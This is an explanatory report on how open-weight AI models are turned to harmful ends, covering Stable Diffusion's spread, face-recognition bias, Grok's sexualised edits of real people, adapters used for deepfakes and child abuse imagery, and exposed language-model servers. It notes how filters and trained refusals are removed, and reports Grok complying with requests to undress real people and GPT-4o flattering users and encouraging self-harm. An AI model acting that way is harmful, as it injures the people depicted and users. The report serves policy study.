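# Harmful uses of open-source AI tools, and whether some applications are harmful whatever their developers intend

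## What an open AI tool is and who controls it after release

An open AI tool is an AI model or program that anyone can download, run on their own machine, alter and share. A model is a large file of numbers used to turn a written request into text, an image or a video. People use open tools to draw, translate, write code and do research, but some also use them to run scams or make sexual images of others without their consent. What anyone can do about such uses depends on who controls the tool, and releasing an open tool gives most of that control to anyone who downloads it.

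### Open code, open weights and hosted models

The term "open" comes from open-source software, which is code that developers release under a licence letting anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. *The Open Source Definition* (Open Source Initiative, 2006) sets ten criteria for such a licence. For example, developers must supply the source code, allow modified versions, and let people use the program in any field, including business and genetic research.

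Developers make an AI model by running training code over a dataset. This produces the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not its licence is fully open source. Newspapers and companies often call such models "open source", but most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data to themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey guided by more than 100 experts, gives the example of Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes their weights under restrictive conditions and does not publish the training code. For the Open Source Initiative to call an AI system open source, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled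 person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Control after release, though, depends on the weights. A foundation model is a large model that others can adapt to many tasks. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines one as open if its weights are widely available, even if the code or data is not released or the developer forbids some uses. The paper uses this definition because many of the risks people attribute to open models arise when developers give up exclusive control over later use, and publishing the weights is enough to do that.

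A hosted or closed model stays on computers that the developer controls. Users reach it through a website, an app or an API (a channel for sending requests between programs), and they never receive the weights. As an intermediate option, some companies let customers retrain a hosted model for their own needs without handing them over.

### Fine-tuning and adapters

Training a large model from scratch is expensive. Kapoor and colleagues put the computing cost of Meta's Llama 2 series at around $6 million in early 2024 prices, and the leading models now cost hundreds of millions to train. Changing a finished model costs far less, which is why publishing weights matters so much.

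Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, usually a small dataset compared with the original, to change what the model does. A clinic might fine-tune a general text model on medical notes, or a university might fine-tune one for a language the original developer neglected.

Training an adapter, often called a LoRA (for "low-rank adaptation"), is a lighter way to modify a model. It leaves the original weights unchanged and produces a small separate file, which the software loads together with the model. For an image model, the file might add a drawing style, a kind of object or one person's face. An adapter does nothing on its own. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that it needs the exact version of the model it was trained for, and that the results with any other version are unpredictable. An adapter is therefore useful only while the original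 weights remain available.

People modify open models on a very large scale. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing models, and traces which models were fine-tuned from which. Civitai, a site best known for image models, reported that users trained 446,000 adapters through its service in 2024 (cited in Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, *Video Deepfake Abuse*, 2025).

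### One image model, from developer to user

Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that makes images from written descriptions, shows how control thins out along the way. It appeared in October 2022.

Several parties helped develop Stable Diffusion v1.5. A copy of Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* names Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser as developers. Rombach worked at a university in Munich and Esser at the company Runway, while the company Stability AI donated computing power. The training images came from a web index compiled by the non-profit LAION. Version 1.5 continued from version 1.2, with 595,000 further training steps.

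Before release, a developer can filter the training data, test the model, offer it only as a hosted service, or keep it private. The developers of version 1.5 chose to publish the weights. Their licence restricts some uses, so the model is open-weight but not open source in the strict sense. They also listed misuses, such as impersonating people without their consent. Once the weights were public, the developers could ask people to avoid these uses but could no longer deny anyone access to the model.

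When Runway uploaded the model to Hugging Face, Stability AI asked the site to take it down as a leak of its intellectual property. A Hugging Face staff member, julien-c, flagged the dispute in *Legal issue(s)*, a public thread on the model's page, and invited both companies to answer there. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach. Stability AI then withdrew its request, and the model stayed up.

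A host such as Hugging Face or Civitai can refuse an upload, set conditions, count downloads and delete a file, but it cannot see what people do with copies on their own machines. Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, nearly two years after release. The company described this as a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Civitai had also been hosting the model, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Within about ten days, a community account had put a copy back on Hugging Face, where the listing later showed 2.36 million downloads. Another copy was still online there in August 2026, with a notice that its owner had no connection to Runway.

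The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Removal does not stop anyone who already has the file or knows where to look.

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune them or train an adapter, then upload the result for others to modify. Whoever modifies the model decides what the new version is for. The original developer can't veto it and may never learn that it exists. The developer's conditions don't reliably carry over to new versions either. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* reports that licences tend to drift away from restrictive commercial terms between a parent model and the models derived from it.

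Each new upload gives a host another chance to refuse a model. In May 2025 Civitai banned models that recreate the likeness of real people, citing new legislation and pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Firms that neither make nor share models can therefore have some influence too. But Civitai gave uploaders a short period of notice. Users organised an archive, and more than 5,000 of the models reappeared on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

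Most people will never install a model and instead use a website or phone app built on a variant of one. The app maker usually runs the model on servers it owns or rents, so it can read and block customers' requests and close their accounts. This gives it much of the control over its own customers that the developer gave up. Whether it uses that control depends on its business, and an app maker who sells abusive images has no reason to. The company that rents out the servers may also be able to step in. Kapoor and colleagues point out that dedicated model-hosting platforms know which models they are running, and that developers could work with them on some forms of monitoring.

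An app maker can see how its customers use the app. When someone runs the model at home, the developer, the host and the modifier receive no record of the request or the image, and only the user can refuse to make it.

### Why a hosted service can be stricter

OpenAI released DALL-E 2, a rival image model, four months before the first version of Stable Diffusion, and kept it on its own servers. According to Kamachee and colleagues, OpenAI reported removing explicit images from the training data, blocking explicit requests and the names of celebrities, and checking each image before delivering it. Users had to register with an email address, and OpenAI could suspend them for suspicious activity and fix its safeguards as problems came up. Researchers later got some explicit images past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make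 sexual images of particular people.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with a filter too, a separate piece of software that compares each finished image with a hidden list of sexual concepts. The model works just as well without it. A hosted service runs such a filter on a machine that users cannot access, but people who run the model on their own computers control both the model and the filter, and can switch the filter off by changing a line of code. Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests, which puts the safeguard in the weights. That takes more effort to remove, but people can undo it with enough fine-tuning.

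A developer can reverse the release of a hosted model, but not of an open-weight one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two of OpenAI's releases from 2025. When outside testers found that an update to the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped supplying the file.

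Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that open AI models are less like ordinary open-source software than they seem. Neither can be recalled after release, but this has been mostly manageable for software. When a programmer finds a security hole, others can often write a fix, and most users want to install it. Flaws in a model take more time and money to study and are often hard to repair. Even when a repaired version exists, a person who wants the model for its harmful abilities has good reason to keep the old one.

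A company's control over a hosted model can prevent harm only if the company uses that control. Around the end of 2025, for example, users of xAI's hosted model Grok were producing up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour.

### Benefits from the same properties

Kapoor and colleagues identify five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. Open models are more widely accessible, allow more customisation, and can be run and adapted locally. Their developers cannot withdraw access once they have given it, and cannot monitor or moderate use. These properties don't divide neatly into three benefits and two risks.

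Running a model locally hides an abuser from the developer, but it also lets a hospital or a bank use the model without sending confidential records to another company. Customisation lets people remove safeguards, but it also lets a small team adapt a model to a language or profession that large companies overlook, and it prevents a few firms from deciding for everyone what a model may say. Scientists benefit because nobody can withdraw the weights. Companies regularly retire hosted models, and nobody can then repeat the experiments that used them. Some studies also need a model without filters. Kapoor and colleagues mention research that simulated human behaviour online, including toxic speech.

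Tse, Galeev and colleagues add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that outsiders can check a developer's claims against the model's behaviour, and that security teams can run a model on their own systems when responding to an attack.

These benefits have limits. Weights without training data are not enough to show where a model's biases came from. Developers of open models generally don't see how people use them, so they lose the feedback that helps improve a hosted service. Releasing the very largest models also widens access less than it seems to, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and skill. Tse and colleagues think this concentrates misuse of such models among well-resourced actors. Many image generators, however, run on a laptop or a phone, so almost anyone can benefit from them or use them to cause harm.

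### Freedom 0

Nearly every argument over open tools involves a licensing rule called Freedom 0, the freedom to run a program as one wishes, for any purpose. The Free Software Foundation's *What is Free Software?* lists it as one of four freedoms users must have for a program to count as free, in the sense of liberty rather than price. The others are the freedoms to study and change the program, to share copies, and to share changed versions. Around 1990 the list had only these three, numbered from 1. Freedom 0 was added later and put first because it was more basic.

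Freedom 0 covers any person or organisation and any kind of task, and users need not tell the developer what they are doing. The Free Software Foundation says that the user's purpose matters, not the developer's. The freedom must also be permanent, so a program is not free if its developer can revoke the licence from a user who has done nothing wrong. The Open Source Initiative applied the same idea in its definition of open-source AI, under which anyone may use a system for any purpose without asking permission.

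Freedom 0 concerns what a licence permits, not what a program can do, so a developer may still publish a program that rejects certain inputs. Users are then free to remove the part that rejects them. Freedom 0 does not exempt anyone from the law. The Free Software Foundation accepts, for instance, that governments may restrict distribution through export controls, and asks only that developers not make obeying those controls a condition of the licence. Many open-weight models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, have licences that forbid some uses. Kapoor and colleagues consider such terms hard to enforce and easy for a malicious user to ignore, so in practice anyone who downloads the weights has something close to Freedom 0.

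When someone uses an open model against another person, does the harm come from a flaw that better engineering could fix, or from the use itself? And if the developer never intended that use, should that decide how lawmakers, hosts and other developers treat the tool?

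## Harm from a faulty system and harm from a harmful use

When an AI system hurts someone, engineers usually look for a fault, such as a bug or skewed training data. *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) argues that some harms occur without any such fault. The paper studies an open-source project for making deepfakes, which are videos that replace one person's likeness with another's. Such a program can work exactly as its developers intended and still seriously harm the person whose face a user puts in a video.

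### The repair test

Widder and colleagues distinguish two sources of harm. An implementation harm comes from a problem in the code, algorithm or data that someone could fix without changing what the software is for. A use-based harm comes from a use that is itself harmful, so better code or data won't remove it.

These definitions imply a test of whether the harm would remain if someone repaired every fault in the system. Suppose a face-swapping program leaks its users' files. Fixing the leak would end that harm. If a user puts a classmate's face into a pornographic video, however, the harm would remain after any repair, and better code would only make the video more convincing. In many cases a repair would remove only part of the harm, so Widder and colleagues place harms on a continuum.

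The test matters because mistaking the source of a harm leads to the wrong remedy. When the harm comes from how a system is used, engineering work on the system is wasted at best, and at worst makes it more reliable for the harmful purpose.

### A fair system for killing the elderly

Widder and colleagues cite a satire in which the harm lies entirely in the use. In *A Mulching Proposal*, Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) write as consultants to Logan-Nolan Industries, an invented company that turns elderly people into food. An algorithm searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties, and an image-recognition system picks out those who look over 60. Drones then collect them. Focus groups dislike the plan, so the company asks the consultants for help.

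The researchers apply a well-known framework under which an algorithm should be fair, accountable and transparent. They check fairness by running the system on 900 photographs. It selects 44.6% of white men who aren't transgender and a smaller share of every other group, in one case only 0.7%. The engineers then add data on 3,000 more people, which narrows the range of rates to between 41% and 57%. The rate for the white men stays the same, so the system becomes fairer by selecting more people from the other groups.

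For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object, and anyone who objects can speak to a human operator. Relatives have 30 days to appeal, and if the company made a mistake, it will supply a replacement elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists the variables behind its decision, and the public can try the model on a website.

An appeals process and an explanation would improve a system that approves loans, but this system would still kill people. Near the end, Keyes and colleagues write that the consultants mistakenly treated every moral problem as one of implementation and never asked whether anyone should be "making people into sausage".

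The satire shows that a system can meet all three standards and still be monstrous, so the standards aren't sufficient, though they may still be useful. Its answer is clear because every reader already condemns the system's purpose, which makes it little help where people disagree about the purpose.

A sequel, *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), takes on pluralistic alignment, the newer idea of fitting AI models to the differing values of many communities. In it, the company surveys 32 communities and measures success by how closely the killing rate for each group matches local preference. One resident is glad to have a say in how the AI decides to kill. Hong and colleagues say in a note that they don't consider all alignment work evil, but they doubt that treating values as a technical design problem is enough if it lets harmful systems go ahead. Public consultation,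 like better data, can leave a system's purpose unchanged.

### Repairing face recognition

Real cases are rarely so clear. British police can search about 19 million custody photographs for a match to an unknown face, and they run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software gives each possible match a similarity score, and police can set a minimum score for the matches it returns.

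*Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) reports a test of this software with photographs of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 reference images. In 3,914 searches the person wasn't in the reference set, so any match was false. At a threshold of 0.8, the software returned false matches in 0.04% of these searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9%. At 0.9 it returned no false matches but found the right person only about 92% of the time, compared with nearly 100% without a threshold.

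This looks like an implementation harm with a readily available partial fix, which police chiefs tried. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a potential match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the following month they persuaded the chiefs to reverse the order. After that, the extra false matches resulted partly from the fault in the software and partly from the police's choice to use a lower threshold that gave them more leads.

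The Home Office has since tested a replacement algorithm that it describes as "without bias". Forces can start using it in 2027, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). If it works as promised, it will flag fewer innocent people as possible suspects. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face-recognition errors by March 2026, mostly of Black people. British forces had reported none from searches of the national database by November 2025, although Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match.

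Face recognition would still enable surveillance if its bias were repaired. Jay Stanley of the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, told reporters in 2019 that the technology, "accurate or not", makes it possible to watch people on an unprecedented scale without suspecting them of anything (Common Dreams, 2019). The writer Zoé Samudzi goes further in The Daily Beast's *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep it That Way*. Samudzi argues that American police already treat Black people as criminals, so anyone who helps software recognise Black faces is refining a tool that the state will use against Black people. If that is right, repairing the bias would make the surveillance more harmful.

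British policy gives this worry some support. The statement that announced the new algorithm also mentioned £11 million to triple the number of vans with live facial recognition, which scans people as they pass. The vans use separate software, so the repair didn't cause that expansion. But ministers want their planned law to help police adopt new surveillance technologies, with safeguards, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). A technology known for racial bias would presumably be harder to expand.

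The repair test can show that surveillance remains after a system is repaired, but not whether that surveillance is wrong. People disagree about whether it is a harm at all. Civil liberties groups call live facial recognition "intrusive" and "indiscriminate", according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. The Home Office credits a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, with 173 arrests, including people wanted for rape and kidnap.

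Some harm comes from the procedures people follow when they use software, rather than from the software or its purpose. The Federation of American Scientists describes a grandmother from Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Face recognition produced the false match, but the Federation also blames people who fail to follow effective procedures when they use such software. A police force could improve those procedures without changing its software or its aims. Widder and colleagues define implementation harm in terms of code, algorithm and data, a definition that does not obviously cover failures of this kind.

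### What open code shows and what it hides

Outsiders can detect some harms much more easily than others. In an open-source project, anyone can read the code and trace each line to its author, so contributors can catch a bad change and hold the person who made it responsible. One member of the deepfake project told Widder and colleagues about a closed face-swapping app whose maker had hidden a cryptocurrency miner in it, which used the customer's computer to earn digital currency at the customer's expense. The miner would have been harder to hide in open-source code.

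The miner was deliberate, but it still counts as an implementation harm under the repair test because the app would still swap faces if the miner were removed.

Reading code is less useful for finding bias in an AI model. The code doesn't show the false-match rate for Black women, so the National Physical Laboratory had to run thousands of searches to measure it. Outsiders need a copy of the system or its owner's cooperation to run such tests, and the British police system was closed. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, heard about the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did and despite regular contact with the Home Office, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

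Publishing a tool's code makes harmful uses easier, because abusers don't have to build the tool themselves and anyone can learn the technique. The code doesn't reveal who is running the program or why. Widder and colleagues conclude that open source supports strong accountability for implementation harms while allowing use-based harms to spread, because developers have made the code transparent but not its use.

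They contrast this with a decision at Google, where employees objected to supplying the US military with AI that could improve the targeting of drone strikes. Engineers could have worked on a fault such as mislabelled images, but the employees objected to the targeting itself. Google knew who its customer was and could decline to renew the contract, while an open-source project often doesn't know who its users are and has no contract to end.

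This account is based on interviews in a single project, and Widder and colleagues warn that open-source communities vary widely. But the point about visibility applies beyond this project, because developers normally get no record of what people do with downloaded copies.

### Two other ways to classify AI harms

The International AI Safety Report 2026 sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks gathered from earlier classifications, classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI caused it, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. It counts an outcome as intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal.

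Neither project has rated the cases discussed here, but their categories suggest these placements:

| Case | Repair test | Safety Report category | MIT coding of intent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miner hidden in a face-swapping app | Implementation | Malicious, but not a use of the AI | Intentional |
| False matches before police knew of the bias | Implementation | Malfunction | Unintentional |
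| False matches after police reversed the higher threshold | Implementation, prolonged by choice | Malfunction | Arguably intentional, since police expected them |
| Accurate police surveillance | Use-based, if it is a harm | No clear place | Intentional |
| A classmate's face in a pornographic video | Use-based | Malicious use | Intentional for the user, not for the developer |

Separating malicious use from malfunction helps in choosing a response, because malicious use calls for keeping a capability away from certain people and malfunction calls for making the system more reliable. The distinction helps less when a system works correctly for an official who means no harm, such as an officer using an accurate camera network to look for a rapist. Some effects of mass surveillance might count as systemic, but software built only to recognise faces falls outside a report on general-purpose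 AI.

Unlike the repair test, the MIT coding separates intentional harm from unintentional harm. This matters because hiding a cryptocurrency miner in an app is much worse than shipping a bug, even though a programmer can remove either. But when the compilers record that a human caused a risk, that human could be the developer, the modifier, the host or the user. With an open tool, these are often different people with different aims, so a single entry for intent can't describe them all.

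The repair test avoids this problem by leaving intent out. For the same reason, it can't settle whom to blame.

### Grok's image editor

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is difficult to place in any of these schemes. It is a hosted system built into the social network X, where users can call on it in public threads. In December 2025 xAI added image editing. Users then asked Grok to undress real people or put them in sexualised outfits, and the results appeared in the same threads.

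Previously, someone who wanted such a picture had to find a suitable tool, obtain a photograph, generate the image in private and then post it. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that Grok reduced these four steps to one public request.

The available figures measure different things. The figure of 7,751 sexualised images an hour is the episode's peak. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made millions of sexualised images of real people in the weeks after the launch, including images of minors. Fontana and colleagues, who cite that estimate, measured the share of Grok's public image-generating conversations that produced a sexualised image of a real person.

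Researchers used ten accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and collected about 2 million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 as cases in which a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. One researcher checked every flagged case by hand and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user appeared to be asking for a picture of themselves. Excluding those, the share is 2.94%.

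About 86% of the confirmed conversations had a single target, and 81% of the targets looked feminine. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals, although that figure is rough because the AI model classified people's public roles correctly only 52% of the time. A fairly small group of 170 repeat users accounted for 56% of the cases.

The sample excludes private chats and deleted posts. It also begins after January 2026, when X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers and introduced blocks on editing real people into revealing clothing. Fontana and colleagues can show that abuse continued throughout the five weeks, but they can't tell whether it fell because they have no comparable sample from before the restrictions.

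This harm could have come from a fault, a harmful use or a design choice, but the evidence points to a harmful use. The users asked for a woman in a transparent dress and got what they wanted, and a better image editor would have made the picture more realistic.

After January, though, the system was also faulty, because Grok went on making sexualised images of real people after X had introduced measures to stop some of these edits. Where a request fell under the new rules, a safeguard had failed, and engineers could improve it without removing image editing, though not easily. In 28% of the confirmed cases, users wanted a particular costume, and they often supplied one picture of the target and another of the outfit. A filter that checks only the text of such a request may not detect the problem.

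Other causes were design choices. xAI let strangers edit one another's photographs and published the results immediately. It could have made the images private, asked for the consent of the person shown, or checked each picture before posting it. Fontana and colleagues therefore treat the abuse as a risk that comes from the service's "design and use" rather than as isolated violations by users. The Safety Report's categories would accurately place the episode under malicious use, but that classification draws attention to the hundreds of users and away from xAI, which could have refused all their requests.

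Widder and colleagues define an implementation harm as one that developers can fix without changing the software's intended use, but they don't explain who decides what that use is or how broadly to describe it. The result of this repair test for Grok's editor therefore depends on what one takes the editor to be for. Blocking sexualised edits of strangers is a repair if the tool is for editing pictures, but it changes the intended use if the tool is for making any edit a user asks for.

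### How design shapes use

The same difficulty arises with tools other than Grok. If designers can make a harmful use easier or harder, then harm from use is partly a result of implementation. Widder and colleagues concede that implementation "is not always cleanly divorced from use", because designers' intentions and the features they build affect how likely people are to use a tool in unintended ways. They cite the philosopher Bruno Latour, who argued that the design of an object, such as a gun, encourages some behaviour and makes other behaviour harder.

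Data on AI video models fit this objection. Kamachee and colleagues searched six Reddit communities for the names of ten popular open-weight model families. Wan 2.x accounted for 16% of the results in three general communities and 40% in three sexual ones, while Mochi 1 accounted for 4.4% and 0.2%. If a model's design had no influence on its use, we would expect its shares to be more alike. Kamachee and colleagues think that training on pornography and weak safeguards made a few open models the main tools for abuse. The counts can't prove this, because users may also prefer a model that makes better videos. They also cover all sexual content, which the researchers use as a proxy for abuse of real people.

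The objection rules out dividing AI systems neatly into faulty ones and misused ones. It weakens the repair test less, as long as one applies the test to a particular harm and a particular repair. For example, one can ask whether a higher threshold would stop these false matches, or whether a filter would stop these images and for how long. On a downloaded model, the filter would work only until the user switched it off.

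## How open models are turned to harmful ends

Someone who wants to do harm with an open model can do so in four main ways. They can use the model as released, strip out its safeguards, retrain it or add an adapter, or reverse the objective it was built to pursue. The skill required ranges from almost none to considerable, and people often combine these methods. The best-documented case is making sexual images of real people, which new techniques have made steadily easier since 2017.

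### Face-swapping code and the first apps

People faked nude photographs long before generative AI, but a convincing fake took time and practice with an image editor. In December 2017, Reddit users began making fakes of famous women with a face-swapping model. Reddit banned their forum, which had more than 90,000 subscribers, in February 2018, and many members moved to a website that published sexual deepfakes and helped people make them (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026).

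These users didn't have to alter the software, because its developers had built it to swap faces. Some developers were also close to the abuse. A popular open-source face-swapping program on the code-sharing site GitHub linked to the new website for technical help.

Apps soon made the software easier to use. One "undressing" app from 2019 had more than 95,000 active users. It couldn't produce images of men because its maker had trained it only on images of women. The harmful purpose was already present in the training data, and customers used the app as supplied.

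Face-swapping programs of this period took technical skill to use, and viewers could often tell that the results were fake. Ding and colleagues point out that the images still seriously harmed the women they depicted.

### From a general model to a particular person

Stability AI released the first version of Stable Diffusion in August 2022. The model's training data came from the web and included pornography and some child sexual abuse material. The company had tested the model with users before release, but Kamachee and colleagues found no public report that anyone had tested whether it could make non-consensual intimate imagery. The only technical safeguard was a filter for explicit images, which users could remove with almost no effort.

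At first, abusers mostly made images of celebrities, whom the model had presumably seen many times in training. Within weeks, in September 2022, researchers published a way to teach an image model a new subject, such as a pet, a product or a classmate, from three to five photographs. Other techniques let people alter only part of an existing photograph. Abusers could now make realistic sexual images of almost anyone from a few pictures on a social media account or in a school yearbook.

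Enthusiasts then trained versions of the model on pornography and built interfaces that people without technical skills could use. The abuse came from combining separate tools, many of which had ordinary uses. For example, a personalisation technique helps an illustrator keep a character looking the same from one picture to the next.

Once one person had trained an adapter, thousands could download it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people on Hugging Face and Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. About 96% of the models depicted women, and the subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many of the listings indicated a sexual purpose, though a model of someone's face doesn't necessarily have one.

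Offenders use adapters against children too. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, warns in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) that adapters can produce realistic deepfakes of a specific child and take little skill or money to make.

Customers of nudification apps don't need to download a model. They upload a photograph and receive a fake nude within minutes. Kamachee and colleagues cite an analysis by the research company Graphika, which counted more than 24 million unique visitors to the websites of 34 providers in September 2023. The app's operator may have stripped, retrained and extended a model to build the service, but the customer doesn't need to know how to do any of this. That matters because many of the people who make such images are teenagers with little technical skill.

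Abusers don't always need an open model. Ding and colleagues cite WIRED's reporting that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis, and the Grok episode was far larger.

### Open video models

By 2025, AI video had reached roughly the point that AI images reached in 2022. The Reddit counts in which Wan 2.x stood out were part of a wider comparison by Kamachee and colleagues. In October 2025 they searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video models from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month, and found ten families. They then examined more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but could count results only in the six Reddit communities, on Civitai, and on a site that archives Civitai's models where Civitai's moderators can't remove them.

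For each family, they compared its share of general results with its share of sexual ones. The four families that they single out had these shares:

| Model family | Reddit search results: general, sexual | Models on Civitai and the archive: general, sexual | Videos on Civitai: general, sexual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wan 2.x | 16%, 40% | 41%, 62% | 91%, 94% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24%, 46% | 9%, 8% | No figures |
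| HunyuanVideo | 9%, 6% | 24%, 16% | 3%, 5% |
| LTX-Video | 11%, under 1% | 3%, 6% | 6%, 1% |

Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Stable Video Diffusion together account for 86% of the results in the sexual Reddit communities. Wan 2.x alone accounts for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai.

Kamachee and colleagues also say all four families are disproportionately used for sexual content, but the evidence for this is weaker. Only Wan 2.x has a larger share of sexual results than of general ones in all three comparisons, while HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video each do in just one. On Civitai, Wan 2.x's share of general video is nearly as large as its share of sexual video, so its lead there may mostly reflect its popularity. Search results are also a crude measure, since a post can mention a model without containing anything made with it.

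All these figures use sexual content as a proxy for abuse, because searching for non-consensual images carries legal and ethical risks and people mostly make and share them in private. The proxy also counts sexual videos of cartoon characters, invented people and adults who agreed to appear. The researchers saw no sign that any of the ten families leaned towards cartoons, but the share of videos that show a real person without consent remains unknown.

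It is unclear how much of the sexual content comes from the models as released. Alibaba, which develops Wan 2.x, says in one sentence of its technical report that it filtered inappropriate material from the training data. Civitai hosts thousands of adapters that make video models better at generating sexual content, so Wan 2.x may owe some of its popularity to such modifications. If so, a developer who tests only the original model will miss much of the risk. Kamachee and colleagues read the documentation for all ten model families and found no developer who reported testing a model after harmful fine-tuning. They wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply.

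In May 2026, a year after Civitai banned models of real people, the researchers searched model names on Civitai and Hugging Face for words often associated with abusive imagery. They found more than 29,000 models, mostly on Civitai. A suggestive word in a name doesn't prove what a model is for, so the search can identify models to examine but can't establish how many are abusive.

### The Internet Watch Foundation's counts

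The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) comes closer to counting the abuse itself because its analysts look at the images. It counts an AI-generated image as realistic child sexual abuse if people can't distinguish it from a photograph. British law treats images that meet this test as photographs.

In the whole of 2025, IWF analysts found 4,512 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. By the end of June 2026 they had already found 6,310 more, a six-month count 40% above the previous full year's, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives a slightly higher 2025 total of 4,586.

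Videos have increased much faster. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) reports that analysts found 3,443 in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. IWF also gives this as a rise of 26,385%, which is correct but is so high because the 2024 count was tiny. Analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, which includes rape and sexual torture, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos they saw that year.

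Images and videos together rose by only 14% in 2025, to 8,029. That implies a total of about 7,000 in 2024, nearly all still images. If the IWF counted both years the same way, still images fell by about a third in 2025, and then their monthly rate almost tripled in early 2026. Offenders may have turned from images to video and back. The totals may also depend on which sites analysts happened to find, since a single forum can hold thousands of images.

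These totals don't separate images made with open models from those made with hosted services, so nobody can tell from them how many of the 6,310 images would not have been made without open models. Other evidence points towards open models, including the adapters trained to depict specific children and dark-web forum conversations read by IWF analysts. In one conversation, an offender marvelled at "just how uncensored" the technology was and looked forward to fine-tuning it.

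### Language models on other people's computers

An unmodified language model can write a convincing scam email, because the request can look much like an honest one. Spammers need a model that nobody monitors, preferably one that someone else pays to run.

SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* describes a large supply of computers that run open language models and accept requests from the public internet. Over 293 days, SentinelOne, a security company, and Censys, which maps computers connected to the internet, recorded 175,108 of these machines in 130 countries. They all ran the models through a popular program that is private by default but that the machine's owner can expose with a single change. Strangers who find one of these machines can often use it without a password, while the owner pays for the electricity. If they use it for a crime, the traffic may appear to come from an ordinary household.

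An attacker could rely on fewer machines than the total suggests. More than a third appeared only once in the 293 days, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. But nearly half of all the machines advertised models that can operate other software. A stranger might be able to make such a model take actions as well as write text, such as retrieving the machine owner's private files.

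The researchers also looked for signs of how people were using the models by reading system prompts, the standing instructions for how a model should behave. They could see the prompts for about a quarter of the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management. They judged that 7.5% of the visible prompts could enable harmful activity, such as hacking, harassment, fraud or, in some cases, the production of child sexual abuse material.

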